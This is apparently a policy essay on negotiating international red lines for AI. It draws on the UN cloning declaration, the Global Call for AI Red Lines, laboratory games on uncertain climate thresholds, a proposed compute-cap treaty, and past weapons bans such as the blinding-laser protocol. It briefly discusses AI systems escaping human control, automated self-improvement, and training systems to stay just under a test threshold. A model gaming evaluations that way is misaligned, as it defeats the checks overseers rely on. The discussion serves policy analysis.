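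Delegates also argued on practical grounds that a partial ban would not work. Cloning for research and cloning for reproduction use the same technique, so researchers who perfected it on embryos would make it easier for someone else to produce a child. The Philippines and Portugal made arguments along these lines. An American official asked the Los Angeles Times how anyone would enforce such a ban once a cloned embryo was in a womb, and whether that would mean forced abortions.

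There was probably a tactical reason as well. The ban on reproductive cloning was the only thing every state wanted, so a government that agreed to it separately would have had less to bargain with when the talks turned to research.

The reason of principle weakens premise 2 the most. Someone who opposes cloning because of what it might do to the child has no objection, on that ground, to an experiment from which no child is born, while someone who opposes it because an embryo is a human life objects to that experiment most of all. They agree about reproductive cloning, but their reasons support bans of different scope. Parties can leave their reasons out of a treaty's text, but if those reasons determine the scope they want, they will still disagree about scope.

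Some AI bans could appear to permit what they leave out. If a treaty banned social scoring but didn't mention facial recognition, a government or campaigner opposed to all mass surveillance might see it as permitting facial recognition.

Governments that wanted to protect embryos could still accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Germany prohibited all forms of cloning at home and would have liked a worldwide ban on them, but its delegate gave priority to a treaty that every country could join. Sudan's delegate opposed both reproductive and research cloning but was unwilling to push his views on others. Governments with the same principles could therefore disagree about whether a partial ban was progress or complicity in research cloning. Belgium had tried to address the concern about complicity by stating that its draft did not endorse research cloning and that any state could forbid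 it, but this did not satisfy the United States.

Timing may also have mattered. The Center for Genetics and Society recounts that the Franco-German plan did not address research cloning, while by 2003 Belgium and others wanted language that explicitly affirmed it. Positions hardened as each side came to see the other's draft as an attempt to settle the question. By then German legislators had also told their government to stop promoting a treaty that appeared to approve the research.

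### A formula that both sides could read their own way

When the delegates could not agree on an outcome, they tried a compromise wording. The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, but it does not specify which forms are incompatible.

Some governments found this convenient. The United Nations reported that South Africa's delegate, who abstained, thought the language was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research. He reasoned that research cloning was consistent with the text because it aims to protect human life. Ethiopia's delegate voted for the same words as a clear message against making human life "the object of experimentation". The British delegate voted against them because they could mean a total ban. Ambiguous wording works only while each party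 trusts that it can keep its own interpretation, and by 2005 little of that trust remained.

A vote on a Belgian amendment shows how far the talks had moved from their starting point. The amendment cited an existing rule against practices contrary to human dignity, "such as the reproductive cloning of human beings". It passed, but 47 states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Probably none of them approved of reproductive cloning, and they presumably objected to a sentence that singled it out.

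The declaration is not binding, and fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Most of the governments that explained a vote against it also said they wanted reproductive cloning banned. Several, including the United Kingdom and Canada, had already banned it in their own law. So the negative consensus on cloning a person survived the talks, and states acted on it individually, but they failed to produce a common rule.

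### A call for red lines that names none

The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign cites the cloning declaration as a precedent and credits it with establishing "a crucial global norm". That is generous, since the declaration's supporters disagreed about what it meant. Like the declaration, though, the campaign began with a formula. Its call urges governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but no prohibitions. The campaign's FAQ gives examples of prohibitions but notes that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line. Scientists and diplomats are to define the red lines.

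Leaving out specific red lines was a deliberate choice. In online discussions after the launch, Segerie wrote that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The signatories were one obstacle, but he added that even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the wordings would have done more harm than good.

After long hesitation, the organizers also decided not to build the message around the word "extinction", because most of the heads of state and organizations would then have refused to sign. The call refers instead to losing "meaningful human control". Segerie described this as the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, and said that early signatories had found it more concrete. A former minister worried about accountability and a scientist worried about human extinction can therefore both sign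 the call.

By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 90 organizations and more than 300 prominent people as signatories, including some AI company staff. Few AI policy proposals have attracted a Nobel laureate in economics, a former president of Ireland and the chief scientist of OpenAI. It is hard to say how many of the signatories would have signed a list of bans.

The cloning talks suggest that the omitted reason could return when negotiators decide exactly what to ban. Somebody who fears extinction may want to forbid the development of any system much more capable than people, whatever its use, while somebody who fears unaccountable decisions may be content with a reliable off switch. When one reader asked why the examples did not include superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Segerie answered that the proposed line on self-improvement was meant to catch its precursors.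 He also offered some "more aggressive" lines, including a ban on releasing any system that a panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. That rule is more definite than anything in the call, and it makes extinction the central concern again.

### The dispute over whether the lines can wait

Critics in those discussions objected that the whole question is which lines to draw. They argued that if the call names none, it amounts to asking for good AI regulation, which almost everybody claims to want. One critic invented some bad red lines in the style of the FAQ's, including a ban on AI systems that communicate anything inaccurate, and found nothing in the campaign's definition to exclude them.

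They also doubted that the examples were real red lines, because a red line should have an identifiable point at which someone has crossed it, and capabilities such as self-replication improve by degrees. The most serious objection was that the signatories had probably agreed to very different things and would discover this in the middle of a negotiation.

Segerie replied that the call was the first step and finding the best lines was the second. He denied that the call was generic. The organizers wanted an international agreement rather than a local law, prohibitions rather than a duty to run tests, and enforcement, all directed at dangers the text names.

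He gave up some ground on thresholds but thought it did not matter much. He wrote that regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft work to a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. They could have set it ten times higher or lower; he cared about having a limit. A technical body could turn the treaty's general terms into measurements and revise them as the science changed. This is the arrangement Sunstein described, in which legislators agree on "a margin of safety" and officials supply the number.

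The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. An arbitrary number is acceptable when everyone agrees on what it measures, and engineers can estimate a plane's failure rate from long experience with its parts. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems escaping human control. The parties would have to agree on what to measure before they could pick a number, and a technical body that chose the measure would be making much of the policy itself. Governments that had signed the formula before its meaning was settled might then dispute the body's authority, much as the United Kingdom dismissed the cloning declaration.

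Responding to the criticism that signatories meant different things, Segerie conceded that negotiating the lines could be painful, but pointed out that people have managed to negotiate other treaties. He also valued the publicity even if the policy never came about, calling some 300 media reports that Nobel laureates wanted global regulation of AI "already pretty good".

An incident at the UN supports the critics. Within days of the campaign's launch, Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council of "the need to ensure that AI never lowers the barriers" to prohibited weapons. Segerie, one of the campaign's leaders, did not want this red line. When a critic brought it up, Segerie answered that the campaign had not been advocating it and that some red lines are "pretty useless" or worse.

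The campaign has since added some detail. At the launch, its example on cyberattacks was a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The FAQ now lists what this ban must cover at a minimum, such as carrying out every stage of an attack on a hardened target without human help, or finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. These are much closer to being testable, although "faster" still needs a measure. For chemical weapons, the organizers point to the international body that oversees the ban on them, which began drawing up a list of possible misuses of AI in March 2026. They suggest that such lists could become the basis of red lines.

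### What governments have done with the call

The first official discussion, in the Security Council the week of the launch, seemed encouraging. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the call there, and by Segerie's account, almost all the members favoured AI regulation or some red lines. China wanted to prevent weapons that operate without human intervention, and France wanted no machine to make life-or-death decisions without human control. The United States, however, rejected "centralized global governance".

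Governments may each favour a red line without all favouring the same one. In the model of police surveillance, each of the four governments rejected something, but no option was unacceptable to all four. A debate in which each member names the ban it would like cannot show whether those bans coincide. The French and Chinese statements on autonomous weapons sound alike, but neither country specified how much human control it would require.

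The organizers have looked for the overlap more directly. They report six workshops in five countries within six months, and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. One of the meetings, in London, drew 76 experts from 16 countries. The same six subjects came up each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
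- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The overlap between workshops is only a weak sign of potential convergence, though the organizers call it one and say that these subjects "surfaced independently" at each workshop. All six appear in some form in the campaign's own published material, which people who attend a workshop on AI red lines have quite likely read. People can also agree on a subject without agreeing on what to prohibit. Delegates to the cloning talks agreed from the first day that the subject was cloning. The organizers' list of official participants includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and Japan, but does not mention the American or Chinese government.

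Mass surveillance is not among the six subjects on which the workshops converged, although it is one of the campaign's examples and all 193 members of UNESCO have endorsed a text against it. This omission may be more informative than the six themselves. It fits the earlier finding that governments disagree about surveillance because some of them value what it gives them.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set out a sequence of diplomatic steps for 2026. Governments could endorse some initial lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February by turning the voluntary pledges that companies made in Seoul into shared thresholds. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum due to meet in Geneva in July, could consult scientists, companies and campaigners and list clear, verifiable lines in its outcome document. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome the lines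 and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

The entry for the Indian summit in the campaign's own progress record is a workshop the organizers held in Delhi during the summit. The record, which runs to the eve of the Geneva meeting, lists no government that had adopted a red line because of the call. It lists friendly remarks by political leaders and interest from UNESCO, which has set up a group of academics and campaigners to refine possible lines.

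Even if the organizers' schedule had held, governments would have ended 2026 with an invitation to negotiate, whereas the call had asked for a finished agreement with enforcement. Everything after July also depended on the hardest step, agreeing on a list of red lines. The organizers had left that list out of the call because they could not agree on the wording and feared losing signatures over it.

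The most specific offer came from the United States, whose government disliked the red-line formula. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". States had agreed to ban biological weapons half a century earlier, so they could take up his offer without first agreeing on what a red line for AI is.

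## How uncertainty helps and hurts agreement on a limit

According to Premise 3, governments that cannot foresee how AI will develop should find it easier to accept the same bans. Whether they do depends on what they are uncertain about. If a government does not know whether it or a rival will come out ahead, it has a reason to want a rule that protects both. But uncertainty about how far it can develop AI before the technology becomes dangerous gives it a reason to go a little further and hope that others stop.

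### Not knowing who will gain

Card players can usually agree on fair rules before the deal, but once they have seen their hands, a player with three aces wants aces to count high. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan built a theory of constitutions on this difference in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People choosing a lasting rule that covers everybody cannot tell how it will affect them, so they look for one they could accept in any position. Brennan and Buchanan called this condition the veil of uncertainty. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on the book, agrees that the veil makes agreement on rules much more likely but leaves open whether it can produce unanimity.

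The veil of uncertainty is whatever the parties really don't know about their future, unlike the ignorance Rawls asked people to imagine, so it can be thick or thin. Oran Young's *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) applied the idea to the rules that states negotiate for natural resources and the environment. Young thought negotiators are often unsure how an arrangement will affect their own country over the years, and that this uncertainty helps them agree.

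The effect fades as one side becomes more confident of winning. Two countries, A and B, are considering a ban on AI systems that could shut down a foreign power grid. Without a ban, the country that builds one first gains 6 on some common scale and the other loses 10. With a ban, both stay at 0. If A's chance of being first is p, it can expect 6p − 10(1 − p), or 16p − 10, without the ban. This is negative when p is below 0.625, so A then prefers the ban. B prefers the ban when its own chance, 1 − p, is below 0.625.

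| A's chance of being first | A's expected result without a ban | B's expected result without a ban | Who wants the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | Both |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −3.6 | Both |
| 0.7 | +1.2 | −5.2 | Only B |
| 0.9 | +4.4 | −8.4 | Only B |

The technology is equally harmful in every row, and only A's expectations change from row to row. Expectations can also be wrong. If each government puts its own chance at 0.7, neither will sign, although they cannot both be right.

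In the last row, B could still get A to sign by offering a concession worth more than 4.4 to A and less than 8.4 to B. That would be an ordinary bargain between parties who know which of them is likely to lead. Uncertainty about who will lead also doesn't matter if accidents or theft of the system would harm its builder by more than 6, because A then wants the ban even when it is certain of being first.

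Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that small changes in this gap may change what states want from an agreement. Seven months is probably enough for the United States to expect to reach the next dangerous capability first, but it is a poor guide to who will lead in twenty years. Uncertainty about who will lead should therefore do more to help agreement on a permanent ban than on a short one. Most members of the United Nations don't have this uncertainty. They know they will not build the most capable models, and they can support limits because they would be exposed to the dangers of those models.

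### Why a known danger point makes restraint self-enforcing

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied uncertainty about where danger begins, using a game that people can play for money. The game models climate change, which may become catastrophic once emissions pass some tipping point. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes it as follows.

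Ten players each receive €11 to spend on poker chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. For every chip the group hands in, each player gets €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group hands in fewer chips than a threshold, each player loses €15. (Everyone also holds €20 that cannot buy chips, so that nobody goes home in debt.)

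Without the threshold, this would be a standard free-rider problem, in which each person leaves the cost to others. A cheap chip brings the group €0.50 in total but returns only €0.05 to the player who paid €0.10 for it, so a selfish player would buy none.

A known threshold of 150 chips gives each player a reason to contribute if the others do. If nine players hand in 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the total with another 15. Those chips cost the tenth player €6 and return €0.75, but keeping them means losing €15. The same holds for each of the others. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement while the rest keep it, so it enforces itself. A total of zero is also stable, because one player acting alone cannot reach 150. But all the players prefer reaching 150, and they can agree to do so by talking beforehand. Barrett had argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that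 a treaty of this sort needs no courts or sanctions, since the catastrophe itself is the penalty for cheating.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, that penalty gives players much less reason to buy chips. Within this range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group, so all the players would be better off if everyone bought the maximum, but each does better still by letting the others buy. If nobody buys expensive chips, the total cannot pass 100, so cheap chips no longer reduce the risk and a selfish player won't buy those either.

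In the model, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, each chip lowers a player's expected loss by €15/R. Buying it is worthwhile only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be no more than about 15.8. Cooperation should therefore hold when the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 and fail when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

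### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg first tested the idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players still cooperated when they did not know how large the loss would be, but stopped when they did not know where the threshold lay. The model explains this difference because a player who goes by averages fears an equal chance of losing €10 or €20 as much as a certain loss of €15, and still knows how many chips will prevent it.

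The 2014 experiment tested the dividing line with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each range. Before buying chips, they proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
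| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145-to-155 game still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the 140-to-160 game, every group suffered it. Widening the range by five chips at either end changed behaviour greatly, and the change came where the model predicted.

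Uncertainty about the threshold did not make people entirely selfish, though. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a companion study, included a version of the game with no threshold. Groups contributed 49 chips on average in that version, 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. An uncertain threshold therefore raised contributions, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe. The players facing it had proposed an average target of 166, more than double what they contributed.

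### Replications and exceptions

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, had already found a similar pattern in a longer game. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player began with €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. All ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was €120. When it could be anything from €0 to €240, only two groups in ten paid in €120, even though they knew the odds of each value. When they did not know the odds either, one group in ten paid in that much in one version of the game and none did in another.

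The results of groups facing the most uncertainty depended heavily on how they started. In the version where no group reached €120, the worst group paid in €6 in the first round and €26 altogether, while the best began with €14 and ended with €118. Players who did not know the target watched each other instead, and they gave less when they thought the burden was unevenly shared.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 people in Australia and added a scientific warning halfway through. They counted how many groups paid in at least $120, the actual threshold in one version and the average in the others. Nine in ten did so when they knew the threshold, and three in ten when it could be anything up to $240. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 raised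 the figure only to four in ten. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised it to seven in ten. (With ten groups in each version, the difference between three and seven could be chance, but contributions after the narrow warning were clearly higher.)

These success rates make the collapse look worse than it was. A group facing a range from $0 to $240 could make itself completely safe only by giving up all its money. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for such a group was about $107, and that purely self-interested players would have paid in about $11. The groups paid in $101 on average, so they cooperated quite well, but the range was so wide that they were still exposed.

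Other results are more mixed. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which uncertainty increased contributions, mostly where the thing at stake was very valuable. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), 90 groups of four shared a resource that would collapse if overused. Groups that knew a range for the danger point did no better than groups that knew only that a danger point existed. This casts doubt on the hope that somewhat better science will produce somewhat better cooperation, and it fits the sharp dividing line in the Barrett and Dannenberg model.

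A field experiment in Colombia does not contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, though it is sometimes taken as a counterexample. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 fishers play a fishing game in groups of four. A climate event might occur, after which a stock of fewer than 28 fish would recover very slowly. The fishers caught less when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down, whether or not they knew the odds of the event. But they always knew that the threshold was 28 fish, and were uncertain only about whether the event would occur.

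The more serious challenge is theoretical. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, objected that the earlier models have everybody decide once, from scratch, whereas real users of a resource have a history. If they have drawn the same amount of water from a reservoir for years without spoiling it, they know that amount is safe. In Diekert's model they can then agree to stay at that level without any idea where the danger point is, as long as the level is valuable enough to protect. Each user refrains from taking more because the extra water is not worth the risk of losing everything, and users become more cautious the more they already have.

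### Whether a red line works like a known threshold

All of this evidence comes from money games, climate and fisheries, so applying it to AI requires inference. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, and expert opinions differ by far more than 10 per cent. If governments behave like the students in Magdeburg, they will declare ambitious limits and then do much less.

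A red line solves this problem only in part by replacing an unknown danger point with a known limit. In the game with a known threshold, players cooperated because they were certain to lose €15 if they fell short. A government that crosses a negotiated line knows that it has broken an agreement, but not that anything terrible will follow, because the real danger may lie well beyond the line. Climate negotiators had this difficulty with their own limit. They settled on 2°C of warming in Copenhagen and were discussing 1.5°C a year later.

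The parties therefore need some other reason to respect a negotiated line. The line may become a focal point, which each party respects because it expects the others to. Or the parties can agree to penalize crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this for climate treaties and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions.

Every player in the experiments also had the same information, whereas governments disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. This disagreement harms cooperation more than shared uncertainty does. In the game, a player who expected to lose €9 rather than €15 would value the last expensive chip at €0.95 in the 145-to-155 range, and so would not pay €1 for it. One sceptical party can therefore break an arrangement that would hold if every party were worried.

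Another difference is that chips add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Restraint in AI may not work this way, since a single developer might cause the disaster. A government therefore has a strong reason to hold back if everyone else does, because its own restraint decides the outcome. But if it expects another to defect anyway, its restraint achieves nothing.

Diekert's argument is the most hopeful for AI, and it suggests a simple rule of going no further than what has already proved safe. But it assumes that the parties can tell whether they are going further and that a previously safe level will remain safe. People find new uses for existing AI systems, and some harms may take years to appear.

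Uncertainty about thresholds mainly affects bans on capabilities. It matters much less for bans on particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because the forbidden act is dangerous every time.

### Researchers on a red line for automated AI research

A ban might cover the ability of AI systems to do AI research. If AI systems could do the work of the people who build them, each generation might produce a better one faster than the last, a process often called an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided over whether to draw a red line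 against it. The interviewers loosely defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

Even those in favour saw difficulties, and the hardest was deciding what to forbid. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would target the danger directly, but nobody can measure autonomous self-improvement. A ban on systems above a certain test score would be easy to apply but might miss the danger altogether. One forecaster said that the more concrete the line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. Companies could make the score an even poorer guide to that risk by training systems to stay just under it. Segerie had proposed leaving such measurements to a technical body, but these researchers doubted that a good measurement exists.

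Participants also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

Participants also disagreed about timing. One thought that developers might reach a forbidden level and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban would have stopped useful progress for nothing. Another worried both about drawing a line too early, which would hold back beneficial work, and about drawing it too late to be useful. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description because a crude rule leaves little room for clever excuses.

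Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, for example mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. This fits poorly with the prohibitions-first argument, because a duty to report is a positive standard. The experts agreed more about what companies should do here than about what they should never do. The evidence is limited, because the sample is small and probably not representative (only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part) and because an AI model sorted the transcripts by position. But the objections have merit regardless of how many people hold them.

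### Drawing the line before the danger is visible

Supporters of red lines reply that clear evidence will come too late. AI capabilities have mostly improved gradually, and developers may pass the point of no return without noticing anything unusual.

Diekert's model supports this reply. Users who take more from the reservoir learn only whether the new level is safe, not how far they are from a dangerous one. If AI capability had ten levels, developers had reached the third without disaster, and danger were equally likely to begin at any of the other seven, the next step would have a one-in-seven chance of crossing into danger. If nothing happened, the step after it would have a one-in-six chance, and the one after that one in five. Each step would be riskier than the last, even though the developers' safety record kept improving. Someone who thinks that the danger, if it exists, would have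 appeared early can reasonably conclude instead that each safe step makes the next one less risky, and a run of safe steps will not settle which view is right.

Better measurement might help, but judging by the climate experiments, it would have to be very precise. Hurlstone and colleagues found a clear rise in contributions only when the warning reduced the uncertainty to 10 per cent either side of the expected threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg add that such warnings tend to come when there is little time left to act on them.

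Drawing a line early can prevent useful work. OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. A ban at that point on anything much stronger would have ruled out the next model, GPT-3, and even some campaigners for red lines now think that such a ban would have been a mistake. An early line protects against a danger that is still uncertain, but a government that expects great benefits from AI, or doubts the danger, will think this protection isn't worth the useful work lost.

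### Writing the exit into the agreement

One way to reduce the premium is to settle in advance how the limit can end. Finke proposes this for an agreement among the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap is easy to state, but it is only a stand-in for danger, since better data and methods let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power. The parties will therefore want to revise it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed gives criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

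Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to complete a data centre for training the most advanced models.

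Finke requires the parties' consent because some will believe in the danger more strongly than others, and an organization that decided alone might set conditions too strict for some and too lax for the rest. This could let governments join without first settling who is right about the danger. Doubtful governments risk five years of slower progress, while worried ones get five years of restraint and a say in what follows.

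The scheme can work only if the parties don't disagree too much. Finke assumes that they all take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they hold similar views of its economic benefits. Few governments talk about AI that seriously today. The least worried party would also have the strongest position when the five-year term ended, because it could end the agreement by refusing to extend it. Finke also notes that developers who expected a fixed term to expire could spend its last months preparing to race ahead.

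An exit condition need not weaken a red line if the parties may lift the ban only after showing that the danger has passed. A fixed end date is a bigger concession, because the ban then ends even if the danger remains. It also makes the veil of uncertainty much less helpful. A country that is seven months ahead cannot know whom a permanent rule will favour, but it can make a reasonable guess about a rule that lasts five years.

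## What past weapons bans show about simple prohibitions

A negotiated limit holds as long as each party expects the others to respect it. Premise 4 is that a simple ban creates this expectation more reliably than a graded limit. Most of the evidence comes from war, where enemies have kept some limits they could not discuss and broken others that took decades to negotiate.

### Why "no gas" can hold without talks

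In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people arrive at the same choice when they cannot communicate. A couple who lose each other in a department store will both go to the information booth if a sign tells separated people to meet there. The sign works because each knows the other has seen it too, even if the booth is not the best meeting place. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

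He thought focal points mattered even when people could talk. A convincing stopping place has to differ in kind from its neighbours, not just in degree. A negotiator who drops from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly stop there, while one who drops to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. An army that retreats to a river can convince the enemy that it will make a stand there, because the river is the most obvious place on the map to stop.

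Schelling applied this to poison gas, which the main opponents in the Second World War did not use against each other. Both sides could understand "no gas" without having to guess at its terms. A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. It might have let only defending troops use gas, or allowed its use only against soldiers. Several of these limits might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

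Schelling made the same case about nuclear weapons in the Korean War in his later book *Arms and Influence*, which *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. If ten bombs were acceptable, there would be no obvious reason to rule out an eleventh. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than ordinary bombs with the same explosive force, so the line between them is in one sense arbitrary. But everybody recognizes that line and expects a war to become more dangerous once somebody crosses it.

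This argument is about bargaining without words, which leaves little room for detailed terms. Governments with time and lawyers can agree on much more complicated limits, and Schelling gave an example that counts against premise 4. The Geneva conventions on prisoners and hospitals were detailed, yet even governments with few scruples largely kept to them in the Second World War. The text was ready before the fighting started, and the alternative was no code at all. A complicated agreement can therefore be a focal point if it is the only one available.

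### Rules, standards and numbers

Lawyers similarly distinguish bright-line rules from flexible standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The standard fits the circumstances better, since 50 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and drivers will tend to judge in their own favour.

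Diplomats wrote a standard of this sort into the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. The rules would have let bomber crews attack a town near the front line if there was a "reasonable presumption" that the troops in it were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Two enemies who applied this honestly could still have disagreed about many towns. No state formally adopted the rules.

A bright line can, however, be set above zero. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of large warships in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The limit was clear because the parties could count each other's battleships. The treaty and its successor lasted 14 years, until Japan, which had long resented its share, let them expire.

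Zero has two advantages over other clear limits. Parties can arrive at it without negotiating, and it treats them alike on paper, so no party has an unequal ratio to resent.

### The comparative record

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area). They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some states broke the limits.

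In one account, the success of a weapons ban depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability is judged by weighing the weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war or an arms race. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether forces can comply with it, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to take part. Military value matters most in this account, and legal form hardly matters, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. In war, enemies hold back mainly because they fear that the other side will respond in kind.

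They find that complete bans, the simpler kind, have mostly worked, while partial bans have mostly failed. The successes include bans on exploding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, and blinding lasers. The failures include limits on submarines and aerial bombing, and rules from 1980 that allowed landmines and incendiary weapons but tried to keep them away from civilians.

Some complicated agreements worked too. American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles were long and detailed, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions look simple because the drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. Signatories promise never to use cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but the definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can disable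 itself. Australia made sure that the definition also excluded an artillery shell it wanted to keep.

### A ban on a weapon that hardly existed

States adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions. It applies to unenhanced vision, so it does not protect someone looking through a telescopic sight. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage optical equipment. A soldier who accidentally blinds someone with a rangefinder does not break the rule.

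*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an insider's account of the campaign for the ban by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). When Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban in 1986, a few states that were interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Sceptics told it that being blinded was better than being killed, and many officials doubted that there should be any limit on the harm soldiers may do to each other in battle. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. The United States was the only country to oppose it outright, but a single objection could have blocked it, since the conference seemed likely to decide by consensus.

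Then a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officially for use against optical equipment, that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought the news helped the campaign because governments could no longer treat the danger as remote and could see that the weapons would spread beyond a few armies.

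Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in favour of a ban. On 1 September the Department of Defense gave up lasers designed to blind and, in the same statement, called lasers in general "absolutely vital to our modern military".

The negotiators took care to protect other uses of lasers. The ICRC had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare with any weapon, but several countries would accept only a ban on blinding lasers. France and Britain worried that soldiers using ordinary lasers might be accused of blinding people on purpose. A few of the most interested states worked out the central wording among themselves and told the rest that no other wording was possible. Many governments said they would have preferred something stricter.

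The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) came into force in July 1998 and has 109 parties. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no military had fielded blinding lasers, although many could have built them. They attribute this partly to how little the ban takes away, since an army can still dazzle an enemy to stop him from aiming. The ban also came before any armed force had come to depend on blinding lasers.

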